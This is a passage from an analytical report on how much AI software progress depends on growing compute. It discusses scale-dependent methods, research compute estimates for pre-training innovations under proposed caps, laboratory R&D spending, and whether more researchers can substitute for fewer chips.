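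These comparisons also mix several kinds of improvement. OpenAI spent about $43,000 training GPT-2 in 2019. Seven years later, nanochat, a small model by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, matched it on a set of reasoning and knowledge tests for $73, about 600 times less. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, a blog post whose author claims no expertise, guesses that cheaper hardware accounts for a factor of 6, better learning algorithms for 5, code better suited to the chips for 2.5, and better training data for 8. Counting FLOP instead of dollars removes the effect of cheaper hardware and most of the effect of better code, which makes chips work faster without reducing the number of operations. But counting FLOP can't separate the effect of better algorithms from that of better data.

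### Whether anyone would have found the methods

A modern chess program running on an ordinary PC from 1994 would have played at the level of the world champion, Garry Kasparov. *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power* (Thompson, Ge and Manso, 2022) cites this result and notes that IBM's Deep Blue reached that level several years later, with far more computing power. The people who wrote the modern program had another quarter of a century of faster computers on which to test their ideas, so the result doesn't show that the programmers of 1994 lacked only better ideas.

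A commenter in the 2023 LessWrong thread made the same objection to all measurements of this kind. They show how much less compute the final method needs, but not whether anyone would have found it if chips had stayed expensive. The commenter thought most of the important methods would not have appeared, because researchers would have lacked the compute for the trial and error that their papers leave out, or would have tested good ideas at too small a scale to convince anyone. Scarce compute would also have pushed them towards hand-made tweaks of no lasting value.

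According to the commenter, hardware gets more than half the credit in estimates that try to isolate the causal effect of more compute. It gets about half in comparisons of how much compute old and new algorithms need, but the commenter regarded that figure as only a loose minimum. Those comparisons assume that faster hardware helps only by running the finished algorithm faster, but it must also help the research at least a little.

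The commenter illustrated this by imagining that computers stopped improving in 2011, leaving researchers with Nvidia's GTX 590, a gaming card with 3 gigabytes of memory. If hardware simply accounts for half of progress, progress would continue at half speed. By 2023 this world would have reached the real world's 2017 level and have Go programs that beat every professional. About a decade later, OpenAI would release GPT-4, trained on cards from 2011, which the commenter thought obviously absurd.

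A laboratory limited to GTX 590 graphics cards could have trained the smaller version of the original Transformer, the 2017 design behind today's language models, if it had thought of the design. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (Sanderson, Foley and colleagues, 2025) gives the training compute as 3.3 × 10¹⁸ FLOP. A GTX 590 could perform at most about 2.5 trillion operations per second, so eight of them running at 35% of peak speed would have finished in five and a half days.

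But a later model, DeepSeek-V3, took about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train with the methods of 2024. A hundred thousand GTX 590s would need thirteen months for that, assuming they could exchange data fast enough and fit their share of the model into 3 gigabytes, which is doubtful. So at least the later part of the half-speed story fails, because no known improvement in methods would have made such a model easy to train on the old cards.

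The freeze would also have affected researchers with small budgets much more than others. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* quotes a long-run price-performance improvement of 30% a year. At that rate, a given amount of computation in 2023 would have cost 23 times as much on 2011 hardware. A large company could have paid that for a project it believed in, but a graduate student could not, and the commenter pointed out that deep learning took off when students could afford GPUs. AlexNet ran on two gaming cards of the 2011 generation, so a freeze a few years earlier might have done more damage than the one in the thought experiment.

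This evidence shows that a freeze would slow some kinds of progress more than others, but it doesn't give a figure for hardware's share of software progress.

### Chess, Go, weather, proteins and oil

Thompson and colleagues tried to measure hardware's contribution in five fields. For each field, they collected records of how well computer systems performed and how much computing power they used, then fitted a straight line to performance against the logarithm of computing power. In every field, computing power statistically explained at least about half of the variation in performance.

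Two quantities that both rise for decades will lie close to such a line even if neither affects the other. Thompson and colleagues therefore repeated the analysis using the change from each observation to the next.

| Field | Improvement with ten times the computing power | Share explained | Share explained when comparing changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | 242 Elo points | 88% | 3% |
| Go | 246 Elo points | 49% | 24% |
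| Temperature forecasts, 3 to 7 days ahead | error smaller by about a third of a degree Fahrenheit | 73–94% | 0–37% |
| Protein folding | 6.7 points out of 100 | 87% | 95% |
| Oil exploration | drilling success up 43 percentage points | 85% | 18% |

The share holds up only in protein folding, which has just five data points and so only four changes between them. The effect itself remains statistically significant in Go and oil exploration, but it is weak in chess, and in weather forecasting it remains significant only for forecasts three days ahead.

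Thompson and colleagues point out that the check is strict, because it counts only immediate improvements and programmers may need years to make full use of a new machine. Random ups and downs also matter more over short intervals. The low shares therefore don't show that hardware was unimportant, but they make the high shares hard to rely on.

Thompson and colleagues rely on engineers' own tests to argue that computing power causes the improvement. Before the US weather agency NOAA asks for a faster computer, it can let a forecast that must be ready in one hour run for two, to see whether twice the computing power would make it more accurate. They also argue that the owners of these systems would not have spent hundreds of millions of dollars on them if more computing power didn't help. This is good evidence that computing power improves forecasts, but it doesn't establish that computing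 power accounts for 94% of the improvement since the 1970s.

The data for oil exploration are also thin. Thompson and colleagues planned to cover four companies but ended up with only BP, because the data for the others were too sparse or implausible. They also removed the downward trend that comes from easy sites running out, so the 85% refers only to the remaining variation.

A more basic difficulty for AI research is that, outside protein folding, the study mostly measures the computing power available to a system when it plays or makes a forecast, not the computing power its developers used to invent and test it. If faster computers led a programmer to a better algorithm that needs no extra power to run, the study does not attribute the improvement to hardware. But algorithms that improved in step with hardware make hardware's share look larger, and Thompson and colleagues say their figures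 implicitly include the changes in algorithms needed to use the extra power. Hardware's true share could therefore be higher or lower than the study's figures. The five fields studied also do not include language-model training.

### Progress without a new idea

Hardware can also raise measured software progress without helping anyone discover anything. This happens when a method is scale-dependent, meaning it saves more in a large run than in a small one.

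Suppose a new training method at 10²⁰ FLOP performs as well as the old method did with twice as much compute, and that this gain doubles with each tenfold increase in training compute. Suppose also that training compute grows 5x a year for four years, during which nobody has another good idea. On a logarithmic scale, a fivefold increase is about 0.7 of a tenfold one, so the gain still grows by a factor of 2^0.7, or about 1.62, each year.

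| Year | Training compute (FLOP) | Gain over the old method | Gain if compute stops growing after year 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 × 10²⁰ | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| 1 | 5 × 10²⁰ | 3.2 | 3.2 |
| 2 | 2.5 × 10²¹ | 5.3 | 5.3 |
| 3 | 1.25 × 10²² | 8.6 | 5.3 |
| 4 | 6.25 × 10²² | 13.9 | 5.3 |

Comparing each year's model with the old method shows software improving by a steady 62% a year. Larger training runs cause all of that growth, so if compute is frozen after year 2, the gain stays at 5.3. Someone who attributed the growth to a stream of new ideas would wrongly expect the gain to reach 13.9 in year 4 despite the freeze. Using the new method as the reference would show no software progress in any year.

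### From LSTMs to Transformers

Gundlach and colleagues think much of the real progress in language models was of this kind. They first tested improvements one at a time, replacing individual features of a small Transformer with older versions and measuring how much more compute the model then needed. The model had 3.6 million parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). Most replacements increased the compute needed by less than a factor of 1.5, and none doubled it.

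The gains also overlapped. Before the Transformer, the standard language model was the LSTM, which reads text one piece at a time and keeps a running summary. Multiplying the separate gains, including the switch from the LSTM, gives a factor of 21.7, but Gundlach and colleagues found that the complete modern Transformer was only 7.9 times as efficient as the LSTM. Including published estimates for improvements they had not tested, such as better data, brought the total to about 76, far below 22,000.

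They then trained both designs at a range of sizes, Transformers with up to 29 million parameters and LSTMs with up to 20.5 million. The Transformers improved faster as compute increased. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the Transformer to reach a fairly easy loss target, and 29 times as much to reach a harder one. Extrapolating the curves to the larger training runs of 2017 gives a factor of about 77.

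The fitted curves have the form loss = 1.9 + A × C^(−α), where C is compute and 1.9 is the part of the loss that no model can remove. The exponent α, which determines how fast the loss falls, is 0.093 for the modern Transformer and 0.067 for the LSTM, so the Transformer's gain over the LSTM rises about 2.4-fold when its compute rises tenfold, a little more than in the invented example. A Transformer with four of its features changed back to older versions has an exponent of 0.089, so those refinements hardly changed how the gain grows with scale.

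The other scale-dependent change is the switch to DeepMind's Chinchilla rule. Under the older rule, which Jared Kaplan and others at OpenAI published in 2020, a developer with ten times the compute makes the model about 5.4 times larger and uses 1.9 times as much data. Under Chinchilla, the developer increases both about threefold. Gundlach and colleagues used DeepMind's published formula to calculate the benefit, instead of training models to measure it. They found a gain of about 1.2 times at 10²⁰ FLOP and 3.7 times at 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, which is their figure for the training compute of a typical notable model of 2023.

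At that size, replacing the LSTM with a Transformer under Kaplan's rule gives an extrapolated gain of 352 times. Chinchilla contributes a further factor of 3.7 and the study's other changes a factor of 2.6, for a total gain of about 3,360 times over the LSTM. On a logarithmic scale, the Transformer accounts for 72% of the total and Chinchilla for 16%, which together make up the 88% that the study reports.

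The 88% overstates hardware's share of progress because it includes gains that also depended on inventing the Transformer, which was already much better than the LSTM in the small experiments. Forethought separates the contributions of new methods and growing compute using figures from an earlier version of the study, in which the total gain between 2017 and 2025 was a factor of 21,400. If training runs had stayed at 10¹⁸ FLOP, the same methods would have gained a factor of 155. That is about half the total on a logarithmic scale, so growing compute was responsible for the other half. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that at 10¹⁶ FLOP, a decade of better algorithms may have gained only a factor of 20, less than the factor of 32 they expect from faster chips over the same period.

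The rate of progress also depends on the reference model. Gundlach and colleagues considered a series of increasingly large mixture-of-experts Transformers, which use only part of the model for each piece of text. Compared with LSTMs, the series becomes about 63% more efficient every year. Compared with ordinary Transformers of the same size, they estimate that it has a constant twofold advantage, so the rate of progress is zero.

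### How far the small experiments can be trusted

These results come from very small models. The final experiments took three days on eight V100 GPUs, and Gundlach and colleagues extrapolate about five orders of magnitude beyond their largest runs. Their estimate of the total gain is 3,360, but it ranges from 485 to 35,860 if they change the difference between the two exponents by 25% in either direction and hold the measured loss at 10¹⁶ FLOP fixed. The two scale-dependent changes still account for most of the gain. Ho thinks the result makes scale dependence more plausible, but he calls the extrapolation heroic and doesn't want to rely too heavily on one paper.

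The comparison may also have been unfair to the LSTM. Researchers have spent years learning how to scale Transformers, but Gundlach and colleagues found very little on how to scale LSTMs. They tuned the learning rate for each design but could not search all the other settings at every size, so a better-tuned LSTM might narrow the gap. But their estimate for mixture of experts may be too low. Forethought cites later papers that found gains of 7x and 20x at larger scales, and those gains were still growing with compute. Gains that large would make the scale-dependent share even bigger.

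Better data is the main alternative to scale dependence as an explanation for past software progress. Ho points out that models have recently improved without much growth in training compute, which better data might explain but scale dependence does not. Companies spend billions of dollars on data, including examples written by experts. Some of this work needs few chips, although the larger models that produce training text for smaller ones need a great many. Gundlach and colleagues did not test data. Comparisons between datasets can also mislead at small scale. Forethought cites a paper that found that filtering out poor text helped in small runs and hurt in large ones.

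Sanderson and colleagues looked for scale dependence in somewhat larger models. They trained a scaled-down version of GPT-2 in two sizes, with about 50 million and 110 million parameters, for 50,000 steps each. To calculate the gain from a modification, they divided the number of steps the unmodified model took to reach its final loss by the number the modified model took to reach that same loss. If the modified model never reached it, they compared the steps each model took to reach the modified model's best loss.

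| Change to the model | Gain at 50 million parameters | Gain at 110 million parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Layer normalisation, which keeps the numbers inside the network in a steady range | 1.84 | 1.42 |
| Rotary embedding, a way of encoding word positions | 1.87 | 1.35 |
| FlashAttention, the same calculation arranged to suit the chip's memory | 1.06 | 1.00 |
| All three together | 3.48 | 1.80 |
| Multi-query attention, which saves memory when the model is in use | 0.67 | 0.93 |
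| Sparse attention, which compares each word with only some of the earlier ones | 0.52 | 0.96 |

Sanderson and colleagues had classed the first three changes as compute-independent, meaning that they help at any scale, and the last two as compute-dependent. The last two did become less harmful as the model grew. But the combined gain from the supposedly independent changes fell by almost half, and two model sizes aren't enough to tell whether the decline would level off. Counting operations also misses some gains. FlashAttention saved almost no operations, yet it cut training time on the larger model from 484 minutes to 320.

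Some of the published figures also contradict each other. On the larger model, both compute-dependent methods reached a lower loss than the unmodified model, sparse attention by a clear margin, so their gains should be at least 1 by the study's definition. If the losses are correct, both methods overtook the unmodified model, which would be better evidence for scale dependence than the gains in the table.

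Sanderson and colleagues did not test the Transformer itself or mixture of experts in their experiments, so they estimated those gains from other papers. Their Transformer estimate of 20x to 50x comes mainly from 2017 translation models. In a post for Epoch AI, Henry Josephson, one of the team, attributed perhaps 99% of the cumulative gain in language models to compute-dependent advances. That figure comes almost entirely from other papers, since neither of the compute-dependent methods the team tested had a reported gain above 1x.

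### What scale dependence changes about restrictions

If training runs could no longer grow and software kept improving 3x a year, a year's progress would take about two and a half years, as calculated earlier. If the freeze also halved software progress on a logarithmic scale, as Forethought's comparison suggests, software would improve only 1.7x a year and the same progress would take almost five years. Even the halved rate may be too high for the future, because most of that improvement came from the switch to Transformers, which developers can make only once.

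A tax that only slows the growth of compute has a similar but smaller effect. If runs grow 3x a year instead of 5x, the gain from the invented method grows 1.39x a year instead of 1.62x, and effective compute grows about 4.2x a year instead of 8.1x. Anyone who ignores scale dependence would attribute the whole loss to hardware and expect software to keep improving at the same rate.

Forethought argues that software progress would erode a cap on training runs only slowly. If so, the cap needs less support from restrictions on research. Forethought also expects that a government that lets compute grow will struggle to slow algorithmic progress. *AI 2040* proposes doing both, letting training runs grow from 10²⁶ to 10³² FLOP by 2035 while slowing algorithmic progress. Forethought doubts that this would work, because a good method whose advantage grows with scale becomes harder to overlook as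 runs get larger. If nobody had invented the Transformer before 2026, even a very poor version might now be a hundred times as efficient as an LSTM. The same reasoning suggests that expensive chips would have delayed the Transformer's discovery.

Software progress may continue even if compute stops growing. Sanderson and colleagues expect developers with frozen hardware to keep finding improvements that work at small scale, and Josephson thinks chip controls will slow progress without halting it. Past progress is also an uncertain guide to how many good methods remain at a given scale. Forethought imagines that each level of compute makes its own set of methods available, so a freeze at today's level might leave many still to find or almost none. Forethought expects reinforcement learning to depend on scale too, partly because a model has to solve some problems by itself before training can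 strengthen what worked, but nobody has yet measured this the way Gundlach and colleagues did for pre-training.

None of these experiments tests the commenter's main claim, that cheap chips made the discoveries possible. Gundlach and colleagues measured how much compute known methods save at different scales, not what it took to find them. They do argue that limited compute hinders discovery, because a method that looks modest in a small run may work very well in a large one. Ho quotes Alex Paino, who worked on GPT-4.5 at OpenAI, on the opposite problem, that many innovations look good at small scale but not at large scale.

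Tom Davidson, who studies how AI might speed up its own development, objects that researchers can extrapolate from small experiments, and that algorithmic progress hasn't slowed even though only a few projects now train at frontier scale. Josephson replies that small experiments have grown. One at a leading laboratory may occupy dozens or hundreds of H100s, far more than an independent researcher can get and more than almost anyone had a few years ago.

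## How much computing power research experiments use

Researchers usually report which models they trained for a paper and on what hardware, so outsiders can estimate how much compute went into a discovery. In *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025), Peter Barnett of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies the risks of advanced AI, estimated this for 36 improvements in pre-training. He wanted to know how many of them researchers could still have made under a compute cap. He concludes that caps alone are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically, and that US export controls are unlikely to slow it in rival countries.

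### The compute behind 36 innovations

Barnett chose Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, whose developers had described their training in unusual detail, and three earlier models that these two build on. He listed the methods the developers used rather than the ones other researchers cite most. These methods range from ways of splitting text into pieces to ways of spreading one model over many chips.

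For each innovation, he estimated the total compute used for all the models in the paper that introduced it. He also recorded the combined peak speed of the hardware, which he calls hardware capacity. For the Transformer, he counted every version in the 2017 paper, including those with parts removed or changed to test what each part contributed. The total is 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, about twelve times what the smaller version took alone. All the versions ran on one machine with eight Nvidia P100 GPUs.

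| Innovation | Operations (FLOP) | Hardware, in H100s | Time on eight H100s at 35% of peak speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Byte-pair encoding, a way of splitting text (2015) | 9 × 10¹⁸ | 0.02 | 1 hour |
| Transformer (2017) | 4 × 10¹⁹ | 0.08 | 4 hours |
| ZeRO, which spreads a model's memory needs over many chips (2019) | negligible | 50 | too few chips |
| FlashAttention (2022) | 6.2 × 10²⁰ | 2.5 | 2.6 days |
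| Chinchilla (2022) | 1.05 × 10²³ | unknown | 14 months |
| Multi-token prediction, which trains a model to predict several pieces of text at once (2024) | 3.85 × 10²³ | unknown | 4.4 years |

Developing ZeRO took almost no operations because it only rearranges calculations that a developer would do anyway. The trained model comes out the same, so nobody has to finish training one to check its quality. But testing whether ZeRO worked on a large cluster required many GPUs, at least briefly. Nine of the 36 innovations, or 25%, used a negligible number of operations, and eight of those nine rearrange calculations in this way.

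For the other 27, the number of operations per innovation has grown 2.53x a year (95% interval 1.86x to 3.38x), and hardware capacity has grown 2.14x a year (1.44x to 2.76x). Barnett estimates that price-performance improves about 1.3x a year, so cheaper chips explain only part of the growth, and the cost of the experiments behind an innovation has roughly doubled each year. Compute for frontier training runs has grown faster, about 5x a year, so the size of published experiments relative to the largest runs has fallen by about half each year.

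### What a cap would have blocked

Barnett considers caps on hardware and caps on operations. His cap on operations covers all the computing an actor does in a given period, such as 10²¹ FLOP a month, whereas most of the proposals described earlier limit each training run. He tests each cap by counting the innovations that could have been developed under it. A cap equal to the training compute of GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model, would have allowed about half of them, and so would a cap of eight H100s.

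But "about half" is an average over a decade, and the recent innovations took far more compute than the older ones. The counts below come from the estimates in Barnett's list.

| Limit on total operations (FLOP) | Allowed, of 28 innovations before 2024 | Allowed, of 8 innovations in 2024 | Allowed, of all 36 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁰ | 14 | 0 | 14 |
| 10²¹ | 18 | 0 | 18 |
| 10²² | 23 | 1 | 24 |
| 10²³ | 26 | 3 | 29 |
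| 10²⁴ | 28 | 8 | 36 |

A cap at the roughly 2 × 10²¹ FLOP used to train GPT-2 would have blocked every innovation on the list from 2024. A cap at 10²⁴ FLOP, the threshold at which the 2025 draft treaty would ban training runs, would have blocked none of them.

The recent innovations may not have needed as much compute as they used. In Barnett's data, researchers with more hardware also used more operations, and a company with a large cluster may test an idea at a much larger scale than necessary. Five of the eight innovations from 2024 came from DeepSeek. Barnett warns that developers tend to cite work from their own organisation, so one company's habits may strongly influence the recent figures.

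The test of hardware caps is incomplete because Barnett could not determine the hardware for 13 of the 36 innovations, including nine of the eleven that used the most operations. Of the 23 with known hardware, 13 fit within the cap of eight H100s and one more is right at the limit. If all 13 unknown cases exceeded the cap, it would have allowed little more than a third of the 36 innovations.

On the other hand, a hardware cap doesn't limit how long experiments can run, so eight H100s could still do the Chinchilla experiments in 14 months. The cap would also have blocked seven of the nine methods for spreading training over many chips, but a laboratory limited to eight chips would have little use for most of them.

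A monthly limit on operations also restricts research less than it appears to, because researchers can spread a project over several months. With 10²¹ FLOP a month, a laboratory could finish any one of 18 of the 36 projects in a single month, or any one of 25 within a year.

A simple count also gives every innovation equal weight. Gundlach and colleagues attribute most of the gain from 2017 to 2023 to the Transformer and Chinchilla. The Transformer would have fit well under the GPT-2 cap, but Chinchilla used about fifty times as much compute as the cap allows.

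Barnett thinks governments may be able to manage algorithmic progress despite his results. He thinks only very tight caps would slow it much by themselves, so governments would probably have to combine caps with other measures, such as legal frameworks.

### What the papers leave out

The published experiments behind all 36 innovations used about 1.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP in total, half of what DeepSeek used for the final training run of V3. At $2 per H100-hour, that much computing would cost about $2.4 million today. A decade of better methods can hardly have cost only that much, so the papers must leave out most of the work.

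Papers rarely report failed ideas or early trials, so Barnett calls his figures a lower bound on the compute researchers used. The innovations may have required less than his figures, because researchers could have used compute more efficiently.

His figures also mostly exclude the compute used to check that a method still works in larger models, which can exceed the compute used in the original research. The list includes both for only a few methods. One is fill-in-the-middle, which trains a model to supply a missing passage. The original experiments used 6.6 × 10²² FLOP, and DeepSeek later used 8.6 × 10²² FLOP for its own tests of the method.

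Barnett also doesn't count the previous research that an innovation builds on. His figure of 1.9 × 10²¹ FLOP for grouped-query attention excludes the research on multi-query attention, the memory-saving method described earlier. Grouped-query attention is a generalised form of that method. Epoch AI reports that researchers tested multi-query attention mainly on small models when it appeared in 2019. Memory was not a major constraint for those models, so the method's value became clear only as models grew.

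But even a large undercount would change the results of the cap test only moderately. If each of the 27 innovations with a compute estimate had used ten times as much compute as estimated, a cap of 10²¹ FLOP would have allowed 14 instead of 18.

Barnett had no data on unpublished methods from closed laboratories such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, and he left out post-training. He points out that post-training has generally used much less compute than pre-training, so its experiments may also have used less, but adds that this may change as developers devote more compute to reinforcement learning. That may already have happened. The most compute-intensive innovation on his list would take about 300,000 H100-hours, while the experiments for ScaleRL, a reinforcement-learning recipe, used more than 400,000 GPU-hours.

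Under a real cap, researchers would use less compute on tests, as DeepMind did with AlphaGo, and perhaps look for methods that take less compute to develop and are more useful in small systems. We can't tell from Barnett's data how much this would help, because the data come from a time when leading laboratories had plenty of chips. He suggests interviewing researchers to find out how the compute reported in their papers compares with the total they used, including on failed experiments.

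### What laboratories spend

Company accounts include spending on failed experiments. OpenAI spent about $4.5 billion in 2024 on R&D compute other than final training runs, nearly 2,000 times the $2.4 million that the experiments on Barnett's list would cost. Much of that money went to work his list doesn't cover, such as post-training and video models, so the ratio is a poor measure of how much the papers omit, but it gives an idea of the scale of research at a leading laboratory.

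Denain and Wu investigated whether OpenAI was unusual. Two much smaller Chinese companies, MiniMax and Z.ai, disclosed their spending on R&D compute when they went public in Hong Kong in January 2026.

| Company and period | R&D compute | Share for final runs | Other R&D compute per dollar of final runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% | $9.40 |
| Z.ai, July 2024 to June 2025 | $216 million | 12.3% | $7.10 |
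| MiniMax, October 2024 to September 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% | $3.40 |

The companies do not publish what their final runs cost, so Denain and Wu estimated it from the models that MiniMax and Z.ai released. Because a company pays for training months before a release, they matched each period of spending with the models released one quarter later. They then divided the operations in each training run by the number a chip performs in an hour, and multiplied by the hourly price of a chip. For pre-training, they assumed that chips reach 15% to 35% of peak speed and cost $1.50 to $3 an hour. They repeated the calculation 50,000 times with values drawn from these ranges.

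MiniMax's higher share depends heavily on one video model, Hailuo 02. Denain and Wu estimate that its final run cost $18 million, with a 90% interval of $5 million to $51 million. Without the Hailuo models, MiniMax's share falls to 12.2%, which is probably too low because the remaining R&D spending still includes Hailuo experiments. Reinforcement learning adds more uncertainty because the article assumes that chips reach 5% to 20% of peak speed at this stage, while its appendix lists 1% to 10%. The lower range would make final runs more expensive and increase their share.

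The OpenAI figure comes from investor documents that journalists saw, which included projections for the last quarter of 2024. OpenAI reportedly spent $3 billion on training compute and also recorded $1 billion for research compute that year, spreading the rest of the research cost over later years. Epoch AI assumed that OpenAI spread the research cost over two years, which makes it $2 billion and brings the total to $5 billion.

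Most of the estimated cost of OpenAI's final runs comes from GPT-4.5. Epoch AI assumed that OpenAI trained the model on 40,000 to 100,000 H100s for 90 to 165 days. Even at the top of both ranges, and at $3 per chip-hour, the run would have cost about $1.2 billion, less than a quarter of what OpenAI spent on R&D compute.

These shares measure spending rather than operations. Denain and Wu point out that experiments use chips less efficiently than final runs do, because jobs fail and chips sit idle between tests. If OpenAI's final runs reached 35% of peak speed and the rest of its R&D only 15%, final runs would account for 9.6% of the spending but about 20% of the operations, which is still a minority. None of the three companies says how much of the rest went to experiments alone.

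DeepSeek's innovations give a rough idea of how much research is never published. The published experiments behind its five innovations on Barnett's list used 5.4 × 10²³ FLOP, less than a fifth of the compute used in V3's final training run. If DeepSeek divides its spending as Z.ai does, those experiments used only a few percent of its R&D compute outside final runs.

More recent accounts don't separate experiments from final runs, but they show research spending growing quickly. Tom's Hardware estimates that Anthropic's spending on compute for training, research and internal use rose from at least $1.2 billion in the first half of 2025 to at least $5.9 billion in the same period of 2026.

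OpenAI's total spending on cloud compute rose from $6.8 billion in 2024 to $16.3 billion in 2025, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026). Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) puts the R&D share in 2025 at roughly half, or about $8 billion. The share may have been higher, because the technology site TechSpot reports that OpenAI paid Microsoft $10.59 billion for research and development that year. If all of this was for compute, R&D took nearly two-thirds of the total.

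### One project or hundreds

If past trends continue, Barnett expects the median innovation in 2028 to need hardware equal to about 1,000 H100s. For innovations that need more than a negligible number of operations, he projects a median of 10²⁴ FLOP, which 1,000 H100s at 35% of peak speed would perform in about 33 days. He thinks caps at these levels might slow algorithmic progress, even though developers used 10 to 100 times as much compute to train frontier models in 2025.

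Barnett bases his conclusion about export controls on how little hardware each innovation needed. He argues that rival countries probably already have enough for current research. This is plausible for any single project, since even 1,000 H100s is a small cluster by current standards.

The conclusion is weaker for a whole research programme, because laboratories pursue many projects at once. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used computing power equivalent to 1.74 million H100s at the end of 2025 (90% interval 1.25 to 2.19 million). If half of that was for R&D, the same share as in its spending for the year, OpenAI could have run about 870 projects of 1,000 H100s each at the same time, or fewer once the chips needed for its final training runs are subtracted. A laboratory with 50,000 H100s for research could run 50. Both have enough chips for any innovation on Barnett's list, but the smaller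 laboratory would take about 17 times as long to test the same number of ideas at that scale.

Followers that narrow this gap by copying tested methods should spend a larger share of their R&D compute on final runs. Denain and Wu looked for this pattern and found mixed evidence. MiniMax has a higher share than OpenAI, and Anthropic has accused MiniMax of extracting more than 13 million exchanges from Claude to train its own models. But Z.ai's share is close to OpenAI's, and so is MiniMax's when Hailuo is excluded.

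Both Chinese companies have large experiment budgets, which Epoch AI takes as a sign that copying does not remove the need for experiments. Epoch AI also doubts that copying could make up for a tenfold difference in compute. A company that knows exactly what to copy still has to do a new training run, which may take three months, while the leaders continue to advance.

A small company may also have little computing to cut outside research and training. In the first half of 2025, Z.ai spent $183 million on R&D compute and $9 million on serving users, according to Epoch AI's breakdown of its accounts. If Z.ai had lost half its chips, nearly all of the loss would have fallen on research and training, whereas OpenAI could have moved chips from its users to its researchers and given up some revenue.

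## Whether more researchers can make up for fewer chips

A laboratory with fewer chips runs fewer experiments, but it can try to choose them better. With more researchers, it can think longer about which ideas to test, design smaller tests and get more out of each result. Economists describe this kind of trade-off with a production function, a formula that says how much a given combination of inputs yields. The usual one for AI research combines experiment compute K and research labour L into a single quantity, research input F:

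F = (γ K^((σ−1)/σ) + (1 − γ) L^((σ−1)/σ))^(σ/(σ−1))

The weight on compute is γ, which is between 0 and 1. The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily labour can replace compute. If compute becomes 1% more expensive relative to labour, a laboratory that minimises the cost of the same research will use about σ% less compute per researcher. If σ is 0, the laboratory needs compute and labour in fixed proportions, so extra researchers add nothing without more compute. Economists call inputs complements if σ is below 1 and substitutes if it is above 1. If σ is exactly 1, the formula becomes K^γ × L^(1−γ), known as Cobb–Douglas. Doubling both inputs doubles F for any value of σ.

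Suppose the two inputs have equal weight and a restriction cuts compute to a fifth.

| Elasticity of substitution | Research input falls by a factor of | Researchers needed to make up the loss |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.9 | 2.4 times as many |
| 1 | 2.2 | 5 times as many |
| 0.5 | 3 | impossible; unlimited researchers restore only 40% of the original input |
| 0 | 5 | impossible; extra researchers add nothing |

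The immediate loss is similar whether the elasticity of substitution between researchers and chips is 1 or 2. The elasticity matters more for whether hiring can make up for the loss. If researchers and chips have equal weights, no number of researchers can make up for a fivefold cut in chips when the elasticity is below about 0.7.

Equal weights are a convenient assumption. At an elasticity of 1, the weight on compute equals its share of research spending, provided the laboratory divides its budget to get the most research. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that researchers' salaries made up about a third of the cost of training models. If compute made up the rest, a fivefold cut in compute would reduce research input by a factor of 2.9, instead of 2.2 with equal weights.

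### From research input to the pace of progress

A threefold fall in research input doesn't necessarily make software improve three times more slowly. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, use a standard equation for the link between the two:

dA/dt = θ × A^φ × F^λ

Here A is the quality of the algorithms, dA/dt is how fast it rises, and θ is a constant. The exponent λ is at most 1 and accounts for duplicated effort, such as two teams finding the same thing. If λ is 0.5, cutting research input to a third at first slows progress by a factor of only √3, or about 1.7.

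The exponent φ describes whether earlier discoveries make further ones easier. If φ is below 1, each further percentage improvement takes more research than the last. A laboratory that falls behind therefore still has easier improvements left to make, so it recovers some of its speed.

For example, let λ be 1 and φ be 0, and let research input triple every year, which makes algorithms improve 3x a year. If a restriction cuts research input to a third and the input then resumes tripling every year, algorithms improve 1.7x in the first year, 2.2x in the second and 2.6x in the third. In the long run they are a third as good as they would have been, which puts the laboratory one year behind. A one-off cut therefore causes a limited delay. The delay keeps growing only if the restriction also slows the growth in chips and staff.

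### Two elasticities from one dataset

Whitfill and Wu tried to measure the elasticity at four companies, using data through 2024 that starts in 2014 for DeepMind, 2016 for OpenAI, 2022 for Anthropic and 2023 for DeepSeek. They wanted to know whether AI systems that do research could speed up progress without more chips. That depends on the same elasticity as the effect of a chip restriction does.

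They estimate the elasticity from how companies respond to prices. When compute becomes cheaper relative to wages, a company that minimises its costs uses more compute per employee, and a higher elasticity means a stronger response. Their baseline model, which uses the formula above, gives an estimate of 2.58, so labour replaces compute easily. If labour and compute have equal weights in the formula, a laboratory that lost four-fifths of its compute could make up for it by employing 2.2 times as many researchers.

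Their other model assumes that useful experiments have to grow with the largest models. It replaces compute in the formula with the number of experiments near frontier scale that a company can run, which is its research compute divided by its training compute. This gives an estimated elasticity of −0.10. The model doesn't allow negative values, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and an elasticity of zero would mean that researchers cannot replace experiments at all.

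A hypothetical company shows how the same facts can give both answers. Over some years, its wages double, the price of compute falls fivefold, and its staff stays the same size. Its research compute and the compute used in its final training runs both grow a hundredfold. Labour has become ten times as expensive relative to compute, and research compute per employee has risen a hundredfold. Since 100 is 10², the elasticity is 2.

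But an experiment near frontier scale now takes a hundred times as many operations, each at a fifth of the price, so it costs twenty times as much. The company runs as many experiments per employee as before, even though they have become ten times as expensive relative to wages, so the elasticity is zero.

Whitfill and Wu repeated both estimates in several ways.

| Variation | Elasticity with compute as the input | Elasticity with frontier-scale experiments as the input |
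|---|---|---|
| Main estimate | 2.58 | −0.10 |
| Only 2020 and later | 1.49 | −0.77 |
| Without 2024, when AI may have begun to help with research | 2.64 | −0.13 |
| Only DeepMind, which has the best wage data | 2.30 | −0.01 |
| Different calculation of compute prices | 0.89 | −0.13 |
| Price changes inferred from local wages | 2.77 | 0.13 |

They describe the results as similar in every case, but 0.89 is below 1, which would make labour and compute weak complements. At that value, the invented laboratory would need more than seven times as many researchers, rather than 2.2 times as many.

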